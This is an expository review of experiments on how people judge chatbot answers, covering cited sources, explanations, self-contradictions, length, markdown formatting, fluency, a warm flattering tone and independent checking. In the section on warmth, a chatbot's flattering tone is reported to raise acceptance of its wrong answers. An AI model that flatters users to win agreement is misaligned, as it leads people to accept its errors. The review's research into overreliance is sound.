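An interaction for agreement means that a feature changes agreement with right and wrong answers by different amounts, as it must if it helps people tell them apart. Sources had this effect. An interaction for accuracy can arise just because a feature makes people agree more with everything, which helps them when the AI is right and hurts them when it is wrong. The significant result for explanations is of this kind, so it is evidence that explanations increase reliance in general, not that they improve judgment.

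Agreement with right answers rose when sources appeared, but this rise was not significant on its own. Sources seem to have improved discrimination less when an explanation came with them, by 7.6 points instead of 16.2, but this difference could be due to chance because the three-way interaction among sources, explanations and correctness was not significant.

Explanations also made people less inclined to look further, whether the answer was right or wrong. When Theta gave a right answer without an explanation, 71.4% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28.2% when it explained the answer. For wrong answers, the figures were 65.3% and 27.6%. In foraging terms, the explanation made another step seem less worthwhile.

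### Who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right final answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source, 24.2% if they had not, and 19.5% if Theta gave no sources. The table gives these results, and those for Theta's right answers, as rates of agreement.

| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discrimination |
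|---|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Sources shown but none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 points |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | +18.7 points |

People who opened a source did far better than those who didn't, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. Some may have missed the relevant passage or failed to combine the facts. For instance, someone who finds a page giving Brazil's population still needs the continent's population to work out whether Brazil has more than two thirds of it.

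People chose whether to click, so these comparisons don't show how much clicking itself helped. Those who opened links may be more careful in general, or may already have suspected that the answer was wrong. Making everyone open a source might therefore improve discrimination by less than the differences in the table.

Readers who didn't open a source had little reason to do better than those who saw none. Links appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so their presence didn't help readers tell which answers were right. The difference between −7.8 and −1.0 is small enough to be due to chance. Even so, 29 people wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Another 45 wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it, which is a much better reason.

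### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that ChatGPT produced by itself. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

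People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The comparable figure for wrong answers without an explanation is about 73%. A contradiction therefore seems to have done little more than cancel the persuasiveness that an explanation normally adds.

The researchers didn't randomly assign contradictions to explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the study didn't show whether a contradiction would make people reject right answers too.

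*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) filled this gap with a follow-up experiment on 604 people in August 2025. It reused the questions, but this time some explanations for right answers also contradicted themselves. One reply said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. People agreed with 85.2% of consistent replies and 62.3% of inconsistent ones. The main analysis assumed that the drop was the same for right and wrong answers, and found no clear sign that people agreed more with right answers than with wrong ones.

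So people notice contradictions and act on them, but consistency is a fairly weak cue. In Kim and colleagues' materials, every explanation for a right answer was consistent, but so were nine of the 12 for wrong answers, which gives the cue a validity of 25 points. Multiplying this by the 22.9-point gap in agreement gives a discrimination of about 6 points for a reader who has no other information. The cue doesn't help readers detect the wrong answers that had consistent explanations, which were the majority.

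Some participants in the follow-up also watched a short video beforehand. Those whose video presented language models as machines agreed with 57.1% of the inconsistent replies, compared with 87.3% of the consistent ones. The video seems to have made them more responsive to contradictions, although it had no significant effect on overall agreement.

### How far the result for sources carries over

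Theta was right only half the time, and the balance between sources and explanations changes with a more accurate AI. If an AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, their final answers would be right 69.2% of the time with sources alone, 72.1% with an explanation alone and 74.2% with both. An explanation alone leads to more right answers than sources alone once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. Someone who accepted every answer from the 90% accurate AI would be right 90% of the time. People who had seen an AI succeed that often would probably accept more of its answers, so these figures show only how the balance shifts.

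The sources were also unusually good. ChatGPT's replies had come without any, so the researchers gave the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and picked three of the five to ten links it returned. All the pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so a link below a wrong answer often led to a page that could correct it. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have taken its error from the page it cites, and opening that page would then only confirm the error. Audits have also found that many cited pages don't address the claim they are cited for.

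Finally, the questions were hard but didn't matter to the participants, who saw one reply to each and could not ask Theta follow-up questions. The results apply most directly to people checking isolated facts they don't already know.

### Random, irrelevant and broken citations

Other experiments have tested the effect of bad sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations either came from a web search for the answer or were drawn at random from other participants' questions.

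Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation produced nearly all of the effect. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations added 0.39 points to trust and random ones added about 0.13. The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but a gain this small could easily be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

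People may not have noticed which citations were random. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when the pointer rested on it, which people did for just 9.8% of cited answers. To account for the 0.27-point loss, these checks would have had to lower trust in each checked answer by almost three points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below cited answers in general. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from chance differences between the groups.

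People who checked citations gave lower ratings. Checking may lower trust, or doubtful readers may check more. The researchers had the second explanation in mind, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. People who checked a random citation did not rate later answers lower, so finding one irrelevant source did not damage their trust in the chatbot.

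In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people who resembled the American adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants rated Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Showing references raised trust by a small but statistically significant 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For some answers, the researchers replaced one reference with a broken link or an irrelevant page. This changed trust by −0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so any loss was tiny.

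Only one reference had a bad link, and the answer's text and the other references stayed the same. A reader could have noticed the bad link only by opening it. People who saw references made on average a third of a click more per page than those who didn't, so even if every extra click opened a link, most would have missed the bad one. The test was therefore too mild to show that people trust hallucinated sources as much as real ones, which is how the result is often read.

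For one of the nine answers, Google's system was asked about government policy to fight inflation but listed measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, although readers could have spotted the mistake from the title alone. The vaccine answer also misreported its source, giving too narrow an age range for a booster, but references had no significant effect on trust in it. Two answers are too few to establish a pattern.

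### Doctors who had to judge every source

The weak response to bad citations might reflect how few people look at them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by making participants assess every citation. They gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with the passages it cited. They had to mark whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could change their own. The passages came from clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, with the relevant sentences highlighted and the source's name hidden.

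The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of this gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. Their judgments of support were also a good guide to whether CORA was right. On 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors found at least one supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that about 85% of its right answers had apparent support, compared with about 46% of its wrong ones, which gives a validity of roughly 39 points.

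The table covers the cases where CORA's advice could have changed the outcome. It shows how often doctors who started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's right one, and how often doctors who started with the right answer gave it up when CORA was wrong.

| Doctor's view of the passages | Adopted right advice | Gave up a right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 points |
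| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 26 points |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 29 points |

Overall, the doctors told right advice from wrong fairly well. When they saw no support for an answer, they almost never accepted wrong advice, but they also rejected a good deal of right advice. When a wrong answer seemed to have support, about two thirds gave up a correct answer of their own. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that settles the question.

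The 65% is based on only 23 decisions, and the study did not randomly assign the doctors' views of the passages. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so believing the answer may have made some doctors readier to see support for it, rather than the support leading them to believe it. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show whether the citations made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice.

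Still, the study suggests that accurate sources do not always help, even when people read them. The doctors had to read these passages, which came from reputable works, but some of the passages did not bear directly on the answer.

### Whether the experiments conflict

Biswas and Lin note that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, and that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. Both can be true because the experiments measured different things. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people accepted it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) draws the same distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is accepting or rejecting what the AI produces.

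In Kim and colleagues' data, ratings and agreement moved in opposite directions. When Theta was wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of seven, while agreement with the answer fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. From the ratings alone, they could have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing. People's confidence in their final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43, even though about two thirds of those answers were wrong.

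*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less when they used the display, but their reliance on the AI didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that some participants had too little time to edit the answers much.

There is still a real difference in how much checking took place. People opened or inspected sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them in the think-aloud study, 26% in Kim and colleagues' main experiment and 10% in Ding and colleagues'. A rough calculation shows why this matters. If links help only those who open them, then:

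gain in discrimination = share of answers whose sources people open × gain when they open them

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, discrimination was 26.5 points higher for people who opened a source than for people who saw none. At an opening rate of 26%, the average gain would be about 7 points, somewhat more than half of the 12-point overall increase when sources were present. At a rate of 10%, it would be under 3 points. These are probably overestimates, since the people who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with. If the cited page repeats the error or is irrelevant, there could be no gain however many people open it.

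Two newer experiments tested sources that bear directly on the claim and are easy to inspect. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation attached to a chatbot's statement about a dataset opened a floating window with the steps and results of the analysis behind it. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw citations tended to rate correct statements as more accurate in one experiment and incorrect statements as less accurate in the other. Showing the code behind the analysis worked less well for incorrect statements, presumably because the code was harder to follow. These experiments also measured ratings rather than decisions, but this time the ratings moved in the right direction for both correct and incorrect statements.

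The experiments don't test the case that matters most for everyday chatbots, a wrong answer with a source that seems to support it. Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, varied the quality of the citations but not the correctness of the answers. Kim and colleagues varied correctness but used good sources throughout. Chanda and colleagues propose varying both at once, by pairing right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, contradicts them, or only matches the topic, or with no evidence.

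## Experiments on headings, bullet points, length and fluent wording

A reader who never opens a source can still see how an answer is laid out and how well it reads. Nielsen argues that a clean layout took real effort for most of the web's history, so people learned to treat it as a sign of value.

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg and colleagues (2002) asked 2,684 people to judge the credibility of two live websites on a similar topic, such as health or news. Their comments mentioned a site's "design look" 46.1% of the time, more than any other feature, followed by how the site structured its information and what it focused on. The comments show what people noticed, but not whether the better-looking sites were more accurate.

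A chatbot produces headings, bullet points and bold type with markdown, which uses ordinary characters such as asterisks to mark formatting, so it can format a false answer as easily as a true one. For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) collected 747 conversations that American adults had with ChatGPT in late 2024. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2.6 headings, 6.8 bullet points, 1.9 numbered points and 10.6 pieces of bold text, but only 0.6 links.

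Training can encourage chatbots to use more formatting. Developers often train chatbots with preference models, which are programs that predict which answers people will like. *From Lists to Emojis* finds that these programs score answers higher when they contain lists, bold text, links or emojis, and that less than 1% biased data can make this bias much stronger. Layout could still be a valid cue to accuracy if chatbots formatted right and wrong answers differently, but the audits of AI Overviews did not measure this.

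### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an answer, and whether that confidence is deserved. They showed each of 179 people a language model's answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others had a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or just a sentence of about nine words giving the answer and a level of confidence.

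People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with no explanation. To find out whether they could also tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used a measure called AUC:

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

AUC measures how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.54 for answers with a long explanation and 0.57 for answers without one. These results were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one. Length therefore acted like the cue in the opening example that raises trust in every answer.

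The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. But the extra reasons should have made the answers easier to judge, and they didn't. Most participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model.

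The same experiment varied how sure the answers sounded. People were much more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those worded "I am not sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, so the tone did not indicate accuracy.

They then simulated a chatbot whose tone matches its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings of answers where tone and confidence happened to agree. In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' ordinary explanations (AUC about 0.6). The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained useful information to pass on. However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate; someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find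 a better one.

### When length competes with accuracy

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared the effects of length and accuracy on how people judge answers. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and then edited the answers by hand. Between them, 377 crowd workers compared every pair of answers to each question in both orders, making 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200.

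Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The difference between two ratings, R_A and R_B, gives the share of comparisons that answer A should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

Expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The table applies this formula to the published ratings.

| Answer A | Answer B | A's expected share, crowd workers | A's expected share, experts |
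|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | Three major errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Three major errors, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | 58% | 31% |
| Three major errors, 100 words | Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 51% | 22% |

Crowd workers gave more weight to an extra 50 words than to three major errors. Not all the errors were subtle; one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Experts liked length as much as crowd workers did but gave far more weight to accuracy. The expert figures are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons.

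Doubling the length raised the crowd workers' rating of correct answers by 121 points and of answers with major errors by 88, so the gap between them grew slightly and the extra length did not hide the errors. Length can still favor a wrong answer when it is long and the correct one is short. The ratings also came from choices about which answer was better, and a longer answer can be more useful even if the reader doesn't believe all of it.

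Programmers showed a similar preference in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* by Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023). An early version of ChatGPT answered 517 programming questions, and 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. Participants still preferred its answers to those on the website Stack Overflow 35% of the time, citing their comprehensiveness and articulate style, and overlooked ChatGPT's misinformation 39% of the time. The researchers did not vary the style of the answers, so they could not measure how much it contributed to participants overlooking errors.

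### The same text in a chat and on a page

Some experiments keep the wording the same and change only the format. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) presented people with short general knowledge texts as an encyclopedia page, a video of a chatbot typing, or speech from a voice assistant. Half the texts were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors. One of the inaccurate texts advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

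In two experiments, with 556 and 666 participants, people were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones when they heard them from a voice assistant than when they read them on a page. Anderl and colleagues conclude that conversation makes errors harder to detect, but the evidence is weaker for typed chat. People did significantly worse with the chat than with the page in the second experiment (p = 0.03) but not in the first (p = 0.21). Participants also only watched the chatbot and could not question it.

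*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a clearer difference. The researchers gave 405 people in Poland two true and two false health texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and asked them to rate the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
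|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The format made no significant difference to ratings of the true texts, but people found the false ones more credible as a conversation than as an article. This means they were worse at telling true from false, at least in their ratings, and not just more trusting overall. They were worst at it with forum posts, so the effect is not limited to AI.

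The result may not come from conversation either, because the formats differed in other ways. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post came from a username that suggested medical expertise. The result could also depend on the topics, because the study used only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication. How often people used language models was not clearly related to how credible they found the texts in the ChatGPT format.

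### Why easy text seems truer

Psychologists often explain the appeal of polished text by its fluency, or how easy it is to read and take in. Anderl and colleagues write that simple words, large type and strong contrast make a message more fluent, and that people tend to find fluent messages more credible. The classic example is the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, whether or not it is accurate. The usual explanation is that repetition makes the statement easier to process.

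Familiarity had only a small effect in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment. People gave higher ratings to claims that were less new to them, but novelty accounted for only about 6% of the variation in ratings of true texts and 2% for false ones. Familiarity was still a slightly useful cue, because the false claims seemed newer to people (4.54 on a seven-point scale) than the true ones (3.75). But trusting what sounded familiar would have misled them about a falsehood that had already spread widely.

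Fluency also doesn't explain the main results of Anderl and colleagues. People found the voice assistant harder to follow than the written page but rated its information as more credible. They found the chat and the page about equally easy to read, so fluency is unlikely to be why they did worse with the chat in the second experiment. However, people who found the texts easier to understand did rate them as more credible. Anderl and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, and suggest testing whether fluency is the cause by making the type harder to read.

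The last row of the table from Wu and Aji comes closer to such a test, because the answer in better English was the one with false content. Crowd workers rated a fluent answer with three major errors about as highly as a correct answer with grammatical mistakes, while experts strongly preferred the correct one. Bad grammar may have made an answer less useful as well as less believable, but it lowered the crowd workers' ratings at least as much as the errors did.

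Chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes, so readers seldom face that choice. Fluency may raise readers' trust in everything a chatbot writes, but it does little to help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Formatting and votes for the better answer

The largest body of data on headings, lists and bold type comes from websites where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. To estimate how far style affects the votes, researchers add it to the formula that ranks the models:

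P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ × Δ)

The β values are the strengths of the two models, and Δ is the difference, in standard deviations, between their answers on some feature, such as the amount of bold text. The weight γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning, and σ converts the total into a probability. A difference of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e^γ.

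LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites at the time. Length had a weight of 0.249, which raises a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. Lists, headings and bold text had weights of only 0.019 to 0.031. The weight for lists was 0.111 before the analysis took length into account. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh.

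*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a larger analysis of a French government site, covered 137,113 votes on 116 models and found a bigger role for bold type. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | On its own | Allowing for other formatting | Allowing for length and wording too |
|---|---|---|---|
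| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

Long answers tend to have more of all three features, so each one looks more influential on its own than it probably is. When the analysis controls for the other features, the estimate for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The 11% increase in the odds for bold text would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary was associated with a larger increase in the odds, 16.8%.

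Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. It was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single question and 3.1% higher odds after at least one follow-up. People may look past the formatting once they are more involved, but those who keep asking may also have different questions or habits.

Voters may be right to favor well-formatted answers if better models also format their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues found that removing the influence of formatting did not bring the ranking closer to results on tests of ability. Across 38 models, the correlation with one broad index of ability was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it, a difference well within the margin of error. This result doesn't support the idea that formatting leads voters to overrate weak models, but it also doesn't show whether a well-formatted answer from a given model is more likely to be right.

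The votes can't settle that question, because they record which answer people preferred, not which claims they believed, and because the researchers didn't control the formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared markdown with plain prose more directly, in a small human study of 30 pairs of answers. Two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, which is compatible with no preference given only 60 judgments. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did, so developers who rely on such judges may end up with more formatting than readers want.

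### Whether layout helps readers find errors

Headings and lists could also help readers check an answer. The earlier work on web pages found that a heading with a strong scent draws people to the part of the page closest to their goal. In a chatbot's answer, such a heading could lead readers to the claim they need to verify. Like a well-placed link, it could make checking quicker and therefore worth doing more often. But it could also lead readers past a mistake elsewhere in the answer.

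Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested part of this idea with people who work in marketing and sales. Participants read an AI's account of its analysis of a company's sales data and listed any flaws. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered bonuses to the best performers. Ten people read ordinary paragraphs. In a second survey, 18 people read answers divided into clearly marked steps, half of which also listed alternatives to each step.

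The steps seemed to make a big difference with only one flaw. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the steps, compared with five of ten who saw paragraphs. With groups this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. When the steps came with alternatives, only four of nine people noticed, perhaps because there was more to read.

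The second survey also used newly generated answers, so the surveys differed in more than layout. Because every task contained at least one flaw, the study could not show whether the steps helped people recognize a sound analysis or just made them more critical.

More elaborate displays have produced stronger results. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary written reasoning with three interactive versions. People who saw the reasoning as an interactive graph identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who read the text. They also took slightly less time, about 58 seconds per question instead of 65. This supports the idea that structure can help people find errors, although an interactive graph does much more than bullet points do.

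A tidy layout may be less helpful when an answer leaves something out, because a neat list can look complete without its most important item. In Virk and Liu's first survey, people noticed faulty logic more often than omissions, and nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* reports that people deciding whether to eat at a restaurant were more likely to mention a missing grade after a conversation than after reading a listing like those on Yelp.

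There is little evidence on the effect of headings and bullet points alone. None of these studies gave people the same right and wrong answers with and without headings and counted how many of each they accepted. Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed, and in 2024 LMSYS announced plans for randomized trials of length and markdown. To measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, such a trial would also have to include answers known to be wrong and ask people whether they believe each answer, as well as whether they like it.

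## Experiments in which people are free to check elsewhere

In most of the experiments so far, people could judge an answer only from what was on the screen or from the links beneath the answer. Outside a study, anyone who doubts a chatbot can open another tab and search. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, let participants do this and recorded which pages they opened.

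### A chatbot with a search button beneath it

The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, and participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. They could then send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened a Google search for the question, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension logged the address of every page they visited.

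Each participant got three right answers and three wrong ones. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave links to its sources, and the researchers made sure that the links worked. Some participants had a neutral version, and others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

The questions were about obscure facts that search results often get wrong. One asked which non-primate animal was first shown to recognize itself in a mirror. The correct answer was the bottlenose dolphin, from a 2001 study, but the chatbot answered elephants, the subject of a more famous 2006 study.

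### Who checked

On any one question, about 55% of people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, even if only a list of Google results. But 82 people did so for all six questions, 54 for some and 63 for none. If everyone had decided separately for each question, with a 55% chance of checking, about six people would have checked all six answers and two would have checked none.

The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers (p = 0.92). A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that the true difference is unlikely to be more than about four percentage points either way. After adjusting for trust and other measured factors, stable differences between people accounted for about 90% of the remaining variation in checking, and differences between questions accounted for none.

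Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor. When trust was one standard deviation higher, the odds of opening an ordinary web page were about 15 times lower. Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that people had before the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who had just found three errors in the chatbot's answers might well have reported less trust, so checking may have lowered trust, in addition to any effect trust had on checking.

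People rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the ordinary pages they visited, or roughly 20 visits across 1,194 answers. Kim and colleagues asked participants in their main experiment not to search elsewhere, and those participants opened a source in 26% of cases. People who were free to search elsewhere preferred to run their own search, even though a link next to a claim may be the quickest way to check it. The search button may have encouraged this. Many also said they looked for agreement between sources, and they may not have counted a page chosen by the chatbot as a separate source.

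### What the checking achieved

The paper's regression tables imply that people accepted roughly two thirds of the right answers and a little under half of the wrong ones. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but having Google one click away did not eliminate overreliance or underreliance.

People who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or Google's AI summaries, gave more accurate answers. Visiting more ordinary pages was not associated with accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with another AI tool can be a useful strategy, but their follow-up analysis weakens the case for it. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they used more than usual, so something else about these people may explain their accuracy.

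The association was also clear only when the chatbot was right. When it was wrong, visits to AI sources did not significantly predict a correct final answer or rejection of the chatbot's answer. If a second AI tool helped, it may have mostly reassured people about answers that were already correct.

The way the researchers chose the wrong answers put ordinary web pages at a disadvantage. For each question, they picked the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who checked could easily find a page that supported the chatbot's answer. For example, Wikipedia's page on megadiverse countries ranked Venezuela above Colombia for plant biodiversity, which supported one of the chatbot's errors. The result is a good reason for caution about disputed facts, but it is little evidence about errors that most websites would correct.

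### Warmth, trust and familiarity

The warm tone didn't significantly affect whether people checked, but it did affect what they accepted. The table converts the regression results into odds. The first three rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

| Factor | Odds of accepting a right answer | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in chatbots | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
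| More familiarity with the topic | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
| Stronger belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | × 0.21 | × 0.15 |
| Warm tone instead of neutral | × 1.9 | × 2.1 |

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm tone raised agreement with the chatbot by almost the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong. Warmth therefore seems to make people readier to accept whatever the chatbot tells them. Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect on wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant (p = 0.03, compared with 0.057 for right answers), but there is no good evidence that warmth works differently on wrong answers. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when they explained their decisions, and four of them disliked it.

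The other factors in the table also moved acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction. Even people who felt they knew the topic were more likely to accept wrong answers, though self-rated familiarity was low, averaging about 2 on a seven-point scale.

People who knew AI terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more likely to choose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not significantly less likely to agree with it. There were four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer still had to find the correct one among the other three. Those who knew more about AI may have been better at this.

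### Answers edited to look alike

Yazan and colleagues removed a few words or links from some answers so that the right and wrong answers to each question had a similar structure. This kept length and layout from distorting the results, but it also made them almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The study therefore shows what people do when right and wrong answers look the same, but not whether they would ignore a cue that did differ between them.

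The browser extension also affected who took part. Most people abandoned the survey after reading the introduction, which asked them to install it. Those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative and more likely than most to take the search button as a hint that they should check. A correct answer earned a bonus of 10 pence, equal to about 29 seconds of pay at the study's hourly rate, so long checks were hard to justify under the threshold rule. The 82 people who checked every time may have seen checking as part of the job.

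Another limitation is that the study used only six questions. The researchers had planned to take them all from a public collection of questions that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of those, so they kept one and wrote the other five themselves. One of the five asked when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct and 2000, for Estonia, as wrong, though they acknowledge that the choice depends on the exact wording. A participant who decided on Estonia after careful reading would count as having overrelied.

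### Chat against search

Other experiments have given people either a chatbot or a search engine and compared the results. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to choose, from each of five pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine that returned ordinary links, while the others used a tool running on GPT-3.5 that wrote an answer without citing sources.

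The first four choices were easy for the language model. In the fifth, it tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right on the four easy choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
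| Right on the hard choice | 93% | 47% |

People who used the language model took half as long and were no less accurate, except when it made a mistake. On the hard choice, all 51 people who used it followed what it told them. The 24 who got accurate information chose correctly, and the 27 who got wrong information chose incorrectly, so their discrimination between right and wrong answers was zero.

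Some people avoided the error without detecting it. Of those who asked only one question, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of them had pasted in the question from the instructions. The other seven got a right answer, and most of them had put the question in their own words. Another 11 people made at least four queries and got only accurate answers.

An earlier version of the paper, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, notes that the wrong cargo figure was abnormally small for such a large car, yet nobody who saw it asked again. Only someone who already knew roughly how much a large car holds could have used this clue. People who used the language model also rated its results as highly for reliability as people who used the search engine rated theirs.

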